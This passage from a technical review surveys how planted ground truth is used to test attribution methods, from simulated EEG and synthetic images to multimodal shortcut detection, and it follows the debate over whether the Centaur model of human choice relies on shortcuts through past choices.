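Nobody knows beforehand which features of an interview or a brain scan a network will learn to use, so there is no known right answer for checking an explanation of the network. Researchers can create one by planting a cue at a known place in the data, and then check whether an attribution method identifies the cue as important.

*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides software that plants the right answer in simulated time series. Each simulated recording is a background signal plus a short feature that differs between the classes, and the program stores which time steps contain the feature. Suppose the feature occupies ten of a recording's 100 steps. If an explanation gives those ten steps 12 of its 20 units of credit, its relevance mass accuracy is 60 percent, compared with 10 percent if the credit were spread evenly. If seven of the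 ten highest-scoring steps lie inside the feature, its relevance rank accuracy is 70 percent.

A correct explanation can still get a low score. If the network relies on only the first three steps of the feature, a perfect explanation credits only those three. Its mass accuracy is 100 percent, but its rank accuracy could be as low as 30 percent.

The planted answer describes the data, and the network may not use the features it identifies. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* scores explanations against the features associated with the label, and treats the features that influence a model as hard to define for any model more complex than a linear one. Researchers can get partial evidence of what the network uses by testing its behaviour, for example on inputs where the planted cue points to one label and everything else points to another. They can also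 set a task in which only one modality contains the information needed to solve it.

### Simulated and real brain recordings

In *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) used planted signals to compare twelve attribution methods. Their 2021 literature search had found only 33 studies that explained an EEG network, most often with the plain gradient, also called a saliency map.

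They placed electrical sources inside a computer model of the head and calculated what 62 electrodes on the scalp would record over one second. The noise ranged from about twice to about 200 times the power of the signal. For each of three tasks, they trained a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the recording to detect patterns:

| Task | What differs between classes | Chance | Accuracy, least noise | Accuracy, most noise |
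|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Time, direction and source of a brief deflection | 25% | 99.5% | 73.7% |
| Frequency | Frequency band of a burst of activity | 25% | 98.0% | 42.0% |
| Location | Side of the brain the signal comes from | 50% | 99.0% | 71.7% |

For timing and frequency, they measured the share of credit that fell on the planted signal. Signals from a source inside the brain reach every electrode, so for location they measured how closely the pattern of credit across the scalp matched the pattern of the signal. They also applied the weight-randomisation check and a similar one with randomised labels.

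Gradient times input, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did well on all of this. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input, here all zeros, and traces the differences back to the input. LRP divides the output among the neurons of each layer in turn until it reaches the input. In a network of this type, LRP gives nearly the same scores as gradient times input, so the success of both is hardly independent evidence.

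The plain gradient often pointed to the right place, but its maps looked much the same after randomisation. So did those from Guided Backpropagation and several other methods. Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, found that the plain gradient passed their tests on photographs. Perhaps a method can find the planted signal and still fail because the signal stands out in the recording. A map that follows prominent activity would then highlight it whatever the network has learned.

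GradCAM scores the features in a late layer and stretches the result back to the size of the input. Its explanations changed after randomisation, as they should. It was the most accurate method for location, but it blurred the timing because the network had already merged neighbouring time steps by that late layer. Its accuracy for location fell faster than other methods' did as the noise increased.

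These results are now mainly a starting point, because they come from one simple network design and from simulated recordings that lack many of the artefacts in real EEG. In *What does my network learn?*, Göktepe-Kavis, Aellen and colleagues (2025) used real recordings, which have no planted answer. They compared EEGNet, a network with three convolutional layers that was designed for EEG, with an 18-layer version of ResNet, which was designed for photographs. One task was to identify which of three pictures a participant was looking at, and the other was to tell whether a stretch of EEG came before or after a sound.

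On participants who were not in the training data, EEGNet scored 0.52 and ResNet 0.53 for the pictures, where chance is 0.33. For the sounds, they scored 0.69 and 0.63, where chance is 0.5. The explanations for the pictures all assigned most of the credit to the first 0.3 seconds, but they differed in location. EEGNet's maps peaked at the back of the head, where responses to pictures are usually strong. ResNet's map highlighted both the back and front of the head under GradCAM, and peaked in the centre under the plain gradient.

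The two networks may have learned different features that predict about equally well, or the attribution methods may have erred in different ways on the two designs. Different methods gave different maps for the same ResNet, so the maps alone cannot show which explanation is right. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) likewise found that several methods agreed only partly about which electrodes mattered to a network that detects depression.

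Göktepe-Kavis and colleagues measured interpretability as the correlation between a map and the participant's average EEG response. GradCAM on an early layer scored highest, with 0.72 for EEGNet and 0.63 for ResNet on the pictures. But a map that copied the size of the response, without using the network, would score a perfect 1. The researchers accept that a low score does not mean the network learned something irrelevant.

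Newer simulations include larger networks. In *EEG-PRISM*, Shama, Amornsirikul and Venkataraman (2026) converted scores for electrodes and time steps into scores for frequencies and brain locations. They tested five networks, three of them pretrained on other EEG data, on simulated signals whose frequency band determined the class. The explanations identified the right band 94 to 100 percent of the time, though classifying the signals was trivial for all five networks. They identified the right brain region, out of five, 60 to 69 percent of the time.

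On recordings of real seizures, the region given the most credit matched the clinical notes about 50 percent of the time. Always choosing the most common region would be right for 45 of the 124 patients, or 36 percent, so the result is less impressive than a comparison with the 20 percent chance level suggests.

### Credit to irrelevant pixels

With images, researchers can plant irrelevant structure along with the cue and measure how much importance an explanation assigns to that structure. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) placed T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on noisy backgrounds. In two of its four tasks, the class depends on which shape appears at its fixed position. In the third, the shapes move and rotate. In the last, both shapes are always present. They are both bright or both dark in one class, and one of each in the other.

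Some backgrounds were independent noise, and others were smoothed so that neighbouring pixels varied together. In the smoothed backgrounds, pixels beside a shape act as suppressors, because a network can use them to estimate the background underneath the shape and subtract it.

Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on three kinds of model, using only images that the models classified correctly. The rate of false credit varied so much with the task and the model that no single figure can represent it. Smoothing the background usually made the explanations worse, and when the shapes moved, it clearly increased the share of credit that fell outside them. On smoothed backgrounds, an edge detector, which marks abrupt changes in brightness and doesn't use the network, beat nearly all the methods in two of the four tasks. Models with similar accuracy could also have very different explanations.

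However, the answer key marks credit given to suppressors as a mistake, which is only one side of the dispute about them. A faithful explanation could therefore score lower than the edge detector. The key is also not quite consistent. In the task with two shapes of varying brightness, it marks every pixel of a shape as important, although no pixel by itself is associated with the label.

Explanation methods also disagree on more realistic images. In *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023) added three to five artificial lesions to brain scans from about 1,000 healthy adults and trained networks to tell round lesions from irregular ones. Nearly all the networks were over 90 percent accurate. In one example, most heatmaps highlighted most of the lesions but not all. Across the test, the methods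 differed widely in accuracy when applied to the same network.

Better methods may reduce false credit. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* introduced PatternLocal, which fits a simple model around one prediction and then measures how each input varies with that model's output among similar training examples. PatternLocal outperformed other methods on the XAI-TRIS images, but it needs enough similar examples. The researchers also tuned every method's settings on images with known answers, which are not available for a collection of interviews.

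A stronger test keeps the image fixed and changes what the network has learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs. In one training set, a faint watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dog pictures and 20 percent of the cat pictures. In a second, it appeared on half of each, and in a third on none. The networks trained on the first set did use the watermark, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where it no longer indicated the class.

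All five attribution methods nevertheless gave the watermarked area about twice the average credit in every group, including the networks that had never seen a watermark. The presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in the area's credit, while whether it had been informative during training explained only 2 to 3 percent. When the researchers reversed the colour coding, so that bright pixels had low values, some methods gave the area less credit with the watermark than without it. This would be expected if a score depends heavily on the size of the input value.

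A heatmap that highlights a watermark is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. Still, the watermark did affect networks trained without watermarks, which did slightly worse when half the test images had one (0.87 compared with 0.90). Some of the importance the heatmaps gave it may therefore have been accurate. The researchers also discarded the sign of the scores, which might have shown that the mark counted as evidence for "dog" only in the first group.

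Other methods have passed tests that vary how much the network relies on the planted feature. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch in a growing share of training images and then added the same patch to test pictures of ships. As the patch became more common in training, more of the highest scores fell on it. *Hide and Seek* (2026) used shortcuts of varying frequency in photographs of faces. As the network's accuracy without the shortcut fell, the paper's own method gave real features less credit (a correlation of 0.85), but a rival method gave them more (−0.84).

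### Counterfactual Modality Attribution

When a network takes both an image and a text, a planted test can also check whether an explanation attributes the prediction to the right modality. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA) for such networks in *Which Modality Decides?*. CMA's baseline for an absent modality is an edited version of the same input that changes the network's prediction.

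Two diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, propose edits to the image and the text. The search favours edits that make the original prediction less likely and stay close to the original input. An edit succeeds only if it changes the prediction and the new prediction stays the same after the program adds a little noise to the image and removes it. The search needs only the network's probabilities, so it also works on commercial models whose weights are secret.

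CMA then runs the network on every combination of original and edited inputs. Suppose the network has classified a chest X-ray and its report as "abnormal", and the log-odds of "abnormal" are:

| Image | Text | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.0 |
| Original | Edited | 2.4 |
| Edited | Original | −0.6 |
| Edited | Edited | −1.0 |

Restoring the original image alone raises the log-odds from −1.0 to 2.4, so the image scores 3.4. Restoring the text alone raises them to −0.6, so the text scores 0.4. The interaction is 3.0 − 2.4 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.2. The three scores add up to 4.0, the difference in log-odds between the original and the edited input, and their shares are 85, 10 and 5 percent. If the search finds several good edits, CMA averages over them.

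The scores depend on which edits the search finds. If a successful edit changes only the image, the edited text is identical to the original, so the text and the interaction both score zero, even if changing the text could also have reversed the prediction.

Finally, CMA looks for unusual profiles. It compares an input's three scores with those of a reference group and measures the distance to the 25th most similar profile. If the distance is unusually large, a person reviews the input along with the edits. An unusual profile is only a reason for review, since some inputs legitimately call for more attention to the image or the text.

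The first test used one network trained to read a digit in an image and another trained to read a number in a text. On 100 inputs to each network, CMA and InterSHAP always gave the most credit to the correct modality. Gradient times input was right for only 12 percent of inputs to the text network, and MM-SHAP for 28 percent of inputs to the image network.

Hasić and colleagues then planted shortcuts. In a set of synthetic digits, a small mark in the corner of the image indicated the digit 0 in 2 percent of inputs, and a line of text revealed the label in another 2 percent. In 2,182 chest X-ray studies from the OpenI collection, a hospital marker on the image indicated "abnormal" in 6 percent. To make sure the networks used these shortcuts, the researchers tested detection only on inputs where the prediction followed the shortcut despite contrary evidence.

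The AUROC here is the chance that an input whose prediction followed a shortcut has a more unusual profile than one without a shortcut. Overlap compares the highlighted area with the planted mark in the image, and 1 is a perfect match:

| Method | AUROC, digits | AUROC, X-rays | Overlap, digits | Overlap, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| InterSHAP | 0.985 | 1.000 | – | – |
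| MultiViz | 0.681 | 0.675 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Gradient times input | 0.713 | 0.460 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MM-SHAP | 0.438 | 0.360 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The perfect score on X-rays comes from at most ten studies with the shortcut and ten without. InterSHAP detected shortcuts just as well, so the edits seem to add little to detection, but they show where the shortcut is, which InterSHAP cannot do. At a threshold that flags the most unusual tenth of profiles, CMA caught every image shortcut and 73.8 percent of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms.

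This method could miss a common shortcut, as Hasić and colleagues acknowledge. The reference groups had 200 digit inputs and 100 X-ray studies, with only four examples of each shortcut, so the 25th most similar profile had to come from an input without the same shortcut. If 30 of the 200 digit inputs had shared one shortcut, an input that used it could have had 25 close neighbours and looked normal. Ellie's follow-up questions in the depression interviews could be such a shortcut, because if a network relied on them for most participants, those participants' profiles would not look unusual.

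The X-ray shortcut was also easy to notice because it changed which input received most of the credit. Without the shortcut, the text received 71.7 percent of the credit on average, and with it, the image received 77.7 percent. A shortcut hidden in the text of the report would probably have changed this split much less, but the researchers did not plant one there.

They also applied CMA to a commercial model, Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, on 47 dermatology cases. The text's share rose from 29.8 percent for the shortest case descriptions to 52.7 percent for the longest. The increase is plausible, but these cases have no planted answer to check it against.

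### From planted cues to recordings of people

The hospital marker reveals the label, sits in one small area and appears in few images. Cues in recordings of people rarely have these properties. In the depression interviews, simple measures of a speaker's voice were almost unrelated to depression severity. A long pause may reflect mood, medication, the question just asked and the speaker's habits at once, so the part that indicates depression has no clear boundary.

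Methods that do best on strong cues may not do best on weak ones. GradCAM's lead on location in the EEG simulation shrank as the noise increased. The watermark study also suggests that a method which mostly highlights whatever stands out will find a bright marker but may miss a faint change in the voice next to a cough.

Planting a strong cue can also change the network being tested. A network that can get the right answer from a hospital marker is less likely to learn subtler signs of disease, so it may differ from a network of the same design trained on the original recordings. Failure in these tests is more informative than success, because a method that misses an obvious marker is unlikely to find a subtle change in someone's speech. A more relevant test would plant several weak cues that overlap with one another and with the speaker's usual way of talking, and make them common enough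 to affect how the network normally behaves.

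## Models of human choice compared with a known decision process

When researchers plant a cue in data from people, they know the cue is there but not how much it mattered to the people who produced the data. When they study choices, they can write the rule by which simulated participants choose, so they know exactly how much each choice depended on each input. Tests on simulated choices matter because psychologists have begun to study networks trained on people's choices as stand-ins for the people. The best known of these networks is Centaur.

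### A language model trained on psychology experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, introduced Centaur as a model that predicts what people choose in any experiment that can be written in words. Its training dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments. The researchers turned each participant's session into text containing the instructions, what the participant saw, every choice and any feedback. In one experiment, participants choose repeatedly between slot machines B and C, and a transcript might record that someone pressed C and lost 8 points, then pressed B and got 0. Other experiments involve remembering letters, comparing lotteries or picking the odd one out of three objects.

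Binz and colleagues built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights. They kept those weights fixed and trained about 105 million added ones, which is only 0.15 percent of the original number but still about ten for every choice in the data. They trained the model to predict only the choices, not the rest of the text. To predict a choice, Centaur can use everything earlier in the transcript, including the participant's previous choices.

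The measure of error is the negative log-likelihood, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p is the probability the model gave to the participant's choice. Lower is better, and a model that gives 50 percent to every choice scores 0.69. On participants held back from training, Centaur scored 0.44 and the original Llama 0.58. Cognitive models, formulas psychologists wrote for particular tasks, scored 0.56. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave about 64 percent to the choice people made, and the cognitive models about 57 percent. Centaur did better than the cognitive model in all but one of the experiments compared.

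It also did well on experiments that were not in its training data:

| New experiment | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot machine task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play by itself, with its own choices fed back into the transcript, because behaving like a person for a whole session is harder than predicting the next choice. In a task with two slot machines, Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points, compared with 52.78 for people. In a game about guessing another player's moves, it correctly guessed 64 percent of human moves but only 35 percent of an artificial player's. People had also been worse at guessing the artificial player's moves.

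Russ Poldrack, a cognitive scientist at Stanford who was not involved in the work, called the Centaur results "pretty impressive" in the New York Times article *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*. Binz and colleagues claim that a model like Centaur is an important step towards a unified theory of cognition, a single account of how people remember, learn and decide. They say the next task is to turn Centaur into such a theory.

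### Whether Centaur takes a shortcut through past choices

Someone who has pressed B five times in a row will often press it again, and a model can use this pattern to predict choices without knowing what the task is. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) tested Centaur with either the task information or the choice history removed. Centaur still beat the cognitive models when the transcript contained no psychological task, and in other tasks it did worse than them when the choice history was removed. Xie and Zhu concluded that much of Centaur's advantage comes from dependencies between successive choices.

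In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition*, Liu and Ding (2026) altered Centaur's prompts on the four tasks where it had the largest lead over the cognitive models. When they deleted the instructions, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks. When they deleted everything except the choices, it beat them on two. They also replaced the instructions with an order to always output J. If Centaur followed instructions, it should have predicted J every time, but it kept predicting the participants' actual choices, again better than the cognitive models on all four tasks.

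The false instruction to press J is a weaker test than it looks. Centaur is meant to predict what participants do, and the transcript contradicts the instruction whenever a participant presses another key. A careful human reader would also conclude that these participants were not following it. The deletions are better evidence, but Centaur still did significantly worse in every altered condition than with the full transcript, so it does use some of the information Liu and Ding removed.

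Live Science asked Centaur's researchers about this study for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking*, but they did not respond. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither paper, said in the article that the wider programme was "not refuted", since only four tasks had been tested and Centaur still did best with the full text. But he thought the burden of proof had shifted.

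The original paper's strongest reply to these criticisms is Centaur's performance on new experiments, which Liu and Ding did not address. Memorised quirks of particular datasets should not have helped Centaur with a new story or a third slot machine, so this is a good answer to the charge of overfitting. It is a weaker answer to Xie and Zhu, because people also repeat their choices in new experiments, and a shortcut based on repetition would still work there.

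### Prediction without a mechanism

In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that a theory of cognition has to specify the mechanisms that produce behaviour, and that Centaur does not. This objection would apply even if Centaur used every word of the instructions. They call Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

Their main argument is that a theory rules out some possible behavior, while Centaur's training method does not. No serious theory of memory allows events to become easier to recall as time passes, or longer lists of words to be easier to remember than short ones. If people behaved that way, the theories would be wrong, but Centaur's training method would fit the new data. If Centaur had predicted badly, nobody would know whether the cause was the data, the training method, the type of network or some of its 70 billion weights,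 and psychologists would have learned little about the mind.

Centaur predicted the artificial player's behaviour poorly, which partly answers Orr and colleagues' objection by showing that the finished model does not predict every kind of behaviour equally well. But they object to the method, and a model trained on artificial players might well have predicted how those players behave. They do credit the project with a valuable collection of data and a convenient way of modelling new experiments.

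In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) likewise value Psych-101 but dispute Centaur's contribution to theory. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, the group's own tests found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. Binz and colleagues had reported a different kind of link with reaction times, which was that people took longer over choices where Centaur's predictions were less certain.

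In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) use the term "ascription fallacy" for observing that a machine performs like a person and then explaining the machine with the theory that explains the person. LAPITHS, their framework for avoiding this fallacy, scores a model on how many of the accepted theory's mechanisms it has, how many kinds of task it covers, and how well its performance matches people's.

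They applied it to the two-step task, in which a participant chooses one of two spaceships. Each spaceship usually flies to one planet and occasionally to the other. On arrival, the participant picks an alien, who may hand over treasure. People partly repeat choices that brought treasure and partly plan based on where each spaceship usually goes. Da Pelo and colleagues gave a third of the structural score to step-by-step learning from outcomes, a third to planning, and a third to memory, split equally between holding information and limited capacity. Centaur received one sixth of the total score, all of it for holding information.

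That low score depends on strict definitions. Da Pelo and colleagues gave zero for learning because Centaur's weights stay fixed during the task. But Centaur's predictions can change after each outcome, because the outcome becomes part of the transcript. They also gave zero for planning, because nothing in the design explicitly combines the flight probabilities with the value of each planet. That leaves open whether training produced something equivalent.

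Da Pelo and colleagues' second argument does not depend on these definitions. They gave five ordinary language models simulated examples of the two-step task to consult, with no training on Psych-101, and some came close to Centaur's fit. If this result holds, a good fit on this task is not evidence that Centaur is special. However, the comparison is rough and covers 300 decisions. The companies' systems did not reliably report probabilities, so Da Pelo and colleagues estimated them by asking for each choice 150 times. They therefore call the comparison with Centaur descriptive.

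Binz and colleagues had already shown a use for Centaur to which most of these objections don't apply. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. From the transcripts, the language model DeepSeek-R1 produced a candidate rule that participants chose the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, followed the most reliable expert. On AIC, a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters, the rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5, so the rule missed a good deal of predictable behaviour.

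In all the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, the researchers found that the participant had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. Replacing the either-or rule with a weighted average of its two parts lowered the misfit to 71.7, as good as Centaur's. The new rule is a formula that anyone can read, and it can be tested against the participants' choices without knowing how Centaur works internally. Centaur was used only to find the choices that the old rule missed, which is a much more modest role than serving as a theory of the mind, and easier to defend.

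### Removing and reordering parts of the transcript

A model of human choice should base its predictions on what participants saw and were told. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) ran the broadest test so far of whether models do this. They trained fourteen models on Psych-101, with between 135 million and 14 billion weights, and tested eight of them.

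They divided each transcript into the instructions, the stimuli (what the participant saw), the feedback and the choices, and removed these in stages. For an experiment with $k$ options, equal guessing gives an error of $\ln k$. The share of learned information that survives a removal is

$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{error after removal}}{\ln k - \text{original error}}$$

With two options, guessing gives 0.69. If the original error is 0.49 and the removal raises it to 0.59, half the information survives. These are the averages over 27 experiments:

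| Version of the transcript | Information retained |
|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 |
| Instructions removed | 0.84 |
| Details of stimuli and feedback replaced by phrases such as "some points" | −0.12 |
| Only the choices and the list of available keys | −0.26 |

The content of the stimuli and feedback accounts for 75.7 percent of the total loss, and the instructions for only 12.5 percent. Oh and Gobet therefore reproduced Liu and Ding's finding that instructions matter little, but the models relied heavily on the stimuli and feedback. Xie and Zhu's result also held on the two sequential tasks they had examined, but not on average across the 27 experiments.

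This is strong evidence that the models use more than the choice history. The size of the loss is harder to interpret. A model with no useful information could score zero by giving every option the same probability, so a score below zero means that the models made confident mistakes, which missing information alone doesn't explain. Transcripts full of "some points" and "a shape" are probably unlike anything in the training data, and that unfamiliarity may have caused some of the loss, as it did when Swift and colleagues filled in missing tumour data with zeros. Oh and Gobet tested their own smaller models, so the result applies to Centaur only by analogy.

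A second test measured how much each prediction varied when the earlier trials were shuffled 50 times. The order made almost no difference in the odd-one-out task, where the trials are independent. It did matter in a task where people chose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, as it should, because that experiment sets each offer according to the previous answer. The models therefore don't rely on order indiscriminately. But a model that ignored earlier trials would also pass the odd-one-out test, and there was only one task of each type.

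Oh and Gobet agree with Orr and colleagues that these models are not theories, but propose using them as noise ceilings, which estimate how well any model could predict people in a given experiment. Small models are enough for this on familiar experiments. A model with 0.6 billion weights could match their reproduction of Centaur, depending on how many added weights they trained. For unfamiliar experiments, they took 18 from Psych-201, the successor to Psych-101. Binz and colleagues describe Psych-201, which has 208,021 participants, in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026). The eight models whose errors had all fallen between 0.509 and 0.537 on Psych-101 now ranged from 0.788 to 1.033. Only three of the fourteen models beat the best language model that had no training on human choices. Such a model may badly underestimate how predictable people are in experiments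 it has not learned.

### Simulated participants with a known rule

Psychologists usually want to know what information people use, but all these tests examine what a model uses. If a model predicts choices almost as well without being given the rewards, the participants may have paid little attention to rewards. Recordings of real people can't test this inference, because nobody knows the rule behind their choices.

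Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations*, tested it on simulated participants, for whom the rule is known. Each participant chooses 200 times among four slot machines whose average payoffs drift. The participant keeps an estimate $Q$ of each machine's value, starting at 50, and after receiving a reward $r$ updates the estimate for the chosen machine:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

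With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.25, a reward of 70 raises an estimate of 50 to 55. The participant also has a habit, which is either to repeat the last choice or to avoid it. The attraction of machine $a$ combines the two:

$$u_a = w\,\frac{Q_a - \bar Q}{c} + (1-w)\,s\,K_a$$

Here $\bar Q$ is the average estimate and $c$ is a fixed scale. $K_a$ is 1 for the machine chosen last time and 0 for the others, and $s$ is +1 for a participant who repeats the last choice and −1 for one who avoids it. The participant picks the most attractive machine 92.5 percent of the time and each of the others 2.5 percent of the time. The weight $w$ sets how much rewards matter, from only habit at $w = 0$ to only reward at $w = 1$.

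For each of seven weights, Xie trained a GRU (a type of recurrent network), a small transformer and Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 simulated participants and tested them on 250 others. Llama was fine-tuned in much the same way as Centaur, but only on this task. For comparison, Xie fitted a simple learning model, which updates values by the formula above but has no habit and uses a single learning rate for everyone.

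The networks predicted well even without the rewards. At $w = 1$, Llama had an error of 0.392 when trained with rewards and 0.475 when trained without them, while guessing gives 1.386. Choices reflect the rewards that led to them, so if someone has stayed with the third machine for ten turns, it has probably been giving high rewards. All three kinds of network also did better than four simple rules, such as predicting that the participant will repeat the last choice at the usual rate, so they had learned more than the tendency to repeat choices.

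Xie then took the networks trained with rewards and, without retraining them, gave each test participant's record the reward history of another participant. The choices stayed the same. The true rule received the same altered records, so its reaction shows how large the effect should be. At $w = 1$, where nothing but reward influences the choices, the results were:

| Predictor | Error with own rewards | Increase after the swap | Response error |
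|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 0.356 | 2.067 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.392 | 0.194 | 0.539 |
| GRU | 0.412 | 0.458 | 0.501 |
| Transformer | 0.463 | 0.084 | 0.592 |
| Simple learning model | 0.556 | – | 0.407 |

When the rewards were replaced with false ones, the typical probability that the true rule gave to the actual choice fell from 70 percent to 9 percent. For Llama, it fell only from 68 to 56 percent. Llama had predicted these participants nearly as well as their own rule could, but the false rewards increased its error less than a tenth as much as they increased the rule's.

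The last column shows the response error, which compares how the swap changes each option's probability under the network and under the true rule. For each choice, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between these changes. If the true rule moves 0.9 of the probability from machine 1 to machine 2 and a network moves only 0.2, the changes differ by 0.7 for each machine, so the response error is half of 1.4, or 0.7.

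The figures in the table also imply the response error of a network that ignored the swap. Whenever false rewards change the machine the true rule is most likely to choose, 0.9 of the rule's probability moves, and an increase of 2.067 means that this happened in about 64 percent of cases. A network that ignored the swap would therefore have a response error of about 0.57. Llama's error was only slightly lower, at 0.539, and the Transformer's was slightly higher. The simple learning model made the worst predictions but had the lowest response error, meaning that it reacted most like the true rule. At weights of 0.7, 0.9 and 1, it had a lower response error than Llama but predicted less well.

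### When the better predictor is also more faithful

Sometimes the model that predicts choices better also responds more faithfully. In Xie's other task, participants search a grid of 25 squares where neighbouring squares have similar payoffs. They use each reward to estimate the value of nearby squares too, and they tend to stay close to the last square. Again at full reward weight, Llama beat the simple learning model on prediction (1.946 against 2.182) and on response error (0.368 against 0.487). The simple model cannot transfer what it learns about one square to its neighbours, which is central to how these participants choose.

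The networks still underreacted to the swap, which raised the true rule's error by 1.504 but Llama's by 0.715, the GRU's by 0.429 and the Transformer's by only 0.015.

The simple model may likewise have succeeded with the slot machines because it resembles the simulated participants, who update values with the same formula. Xie tested this by generating the choices with trained networks instead of the rule. When a GRU generated the choices, newly trained GRUs predicted better than the simple model in all 21 comparisons but had a lower response error in only 12. These generators reacted much less to rewards than the original rule did, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of resemblance. It does suggest that simple models are not always more faithful.

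### From "the network barely needs it" to "people barely used it"

A network can predict people's choices without depending on the same information they did. Past choices and past rewards carry overlapping information, so a network can rely on past choices even when rewards drove the person's decisions. In the slot machine task, the participants had no habit and chose entirely by reward. Swapping the rewards raised the trained Transformer's error by 0.084. A psychologist who had only the choices and the Transformer might wrongly conclude from this increase that the participants acted mostly out of habit.

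The inference can also fail in the other direction. When Xie deleted the rewards from the Transformer's input instead of swapping them, its error rose by 0.257 at $w = 0$, where rewards play no part in the participants' choices. Deletion also moves the remaining choices to new positions in the sequence, which may have caused the increase. Even for the true rule, the size of the effect depends on the alteration. In a separate set of simulated participants with $w = 1$, the true rule's error rose by 2.060 when the rewards were replaced with another participant's, and by 1.043 when they were all set to 50.

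This weakens the conclusions that both sides of the Centaur dispute draw about people. Centaur's success without instructions does not mean that participants ignored their instructions. Similarly, the collapse of Oh and Gobet's models without stimuli and feedback does not measure how heavily participants relied on that information. The same caution applies to other recordings. When Tang and colleagues swapped audio between interviews, their network's predictions stayed the same. This showed that the network did not use the voice, but depression may still change it.

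Xie's participants are synthetic, and their rules are much simpler than anything a person is likely to follow. The results for Llama come from a single training run at each weight, and Xie did not test Centaur itself. The networks also differ in size, previous training and the form in which they receive the data, so the experiment cannot show why one reacts more than another. These limits make it hard to tell how large the gap is in real studies, but they matter less for the main conclusion, because one clear counterexample is enough to show that an inference is unsafe.

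A more basic limit is that the past choices stay fixed when the rewards are altered, as later events did when Bento and colleagues removed an event from a bank record. A real participant who received different rewards would soon have chosen different machines, but the altered records pair a person's choices with rewards that person didn't receive. The true rule receives the same inconsistent records, so comparing it with the networks is fair, but a network trained to predict choices can reasonably discount rewards that don't fit them.

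Xie recommends running this kind of simulation before drawing conclusions from an ablation on human data. A researcher would write one or more plausible rules, train the same type of network on choices simulated from them, and check whether removing an input affects the network as much as it affects the rule. A mismatch would be a good reason to distrust the ablation, but a match would be weaker evidence in its favor, since real participants may follow a rule that nobody thought to simulate.

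## Tests that remove a modality and put it back

Patients often haven't had one of the tests that a medical network takes as input. The network can still make a prediction, but an attribution method may attribute that prediction partly to a test that nobody performed. Researchers can study this problem in people with complete records by hiding the result of one test, explaining the prediction made without it, then restoring the real result and seeing what changes.

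Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, ran this kind of test on data from 307 people with mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that sometimes leads to dementia. The network had to predict which of them would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years, and 91 did. Each record had six modalities: an MRI scan, a PET scan for amyloid (a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease), a spinal fluid test, a genetic test, scores on cognitive tests, and basic facts such as age. Any clinic can collect the last two, so Kamalov always kept those and hid every combination of the other four. The network, a small transformer, is not fully end-to-end because it receives measurements taken from the scans instead of the images.

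### Phantom attribution

Kamalov calculated a Shapley value for each modality and defined phantom attribution as the share of all credit that goes to tests the network never received. If $M$ is the set of missing tests, the share is

$$\frac{\sum_{k \in M} |\phi_k|}{\sum_{k} |\phi_k|}$$

Suppose a network's output is $m + a$, where $m$ measures memory problems and $a$ measures amyloid, both relative to the average person. A patient has poor memory, $m = 2$, and no PET scan. People with poor memory tend to have more amyloid, so a program fills in $a = 1$. Memory then gets a credit of 2 and amyloid gets 1, so a third of the credit goes to something that was never measured. Since the amyloid value was inferred only from the memory score, the memory score has in effect been credited twice. If a scan later shows $a = -1$, the output falls from 3 to 1.

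Kamalov compared five ways of handling a missing test. The Shapley values also need a baseline, and the table shows the results with two of them:

| Treatment of a missing test | Phantom share, baseline of random participants | Phantom share, baseline of average values |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the average | 17.8% | 0.0% |
| Estimate it from the other modalities | 22.6% | 20.7% |
| Fill in the average and add a "missing" flag | 11.7% | 11.8% |
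| Use a placeholder learned in training | 13.5% | 19.7% |
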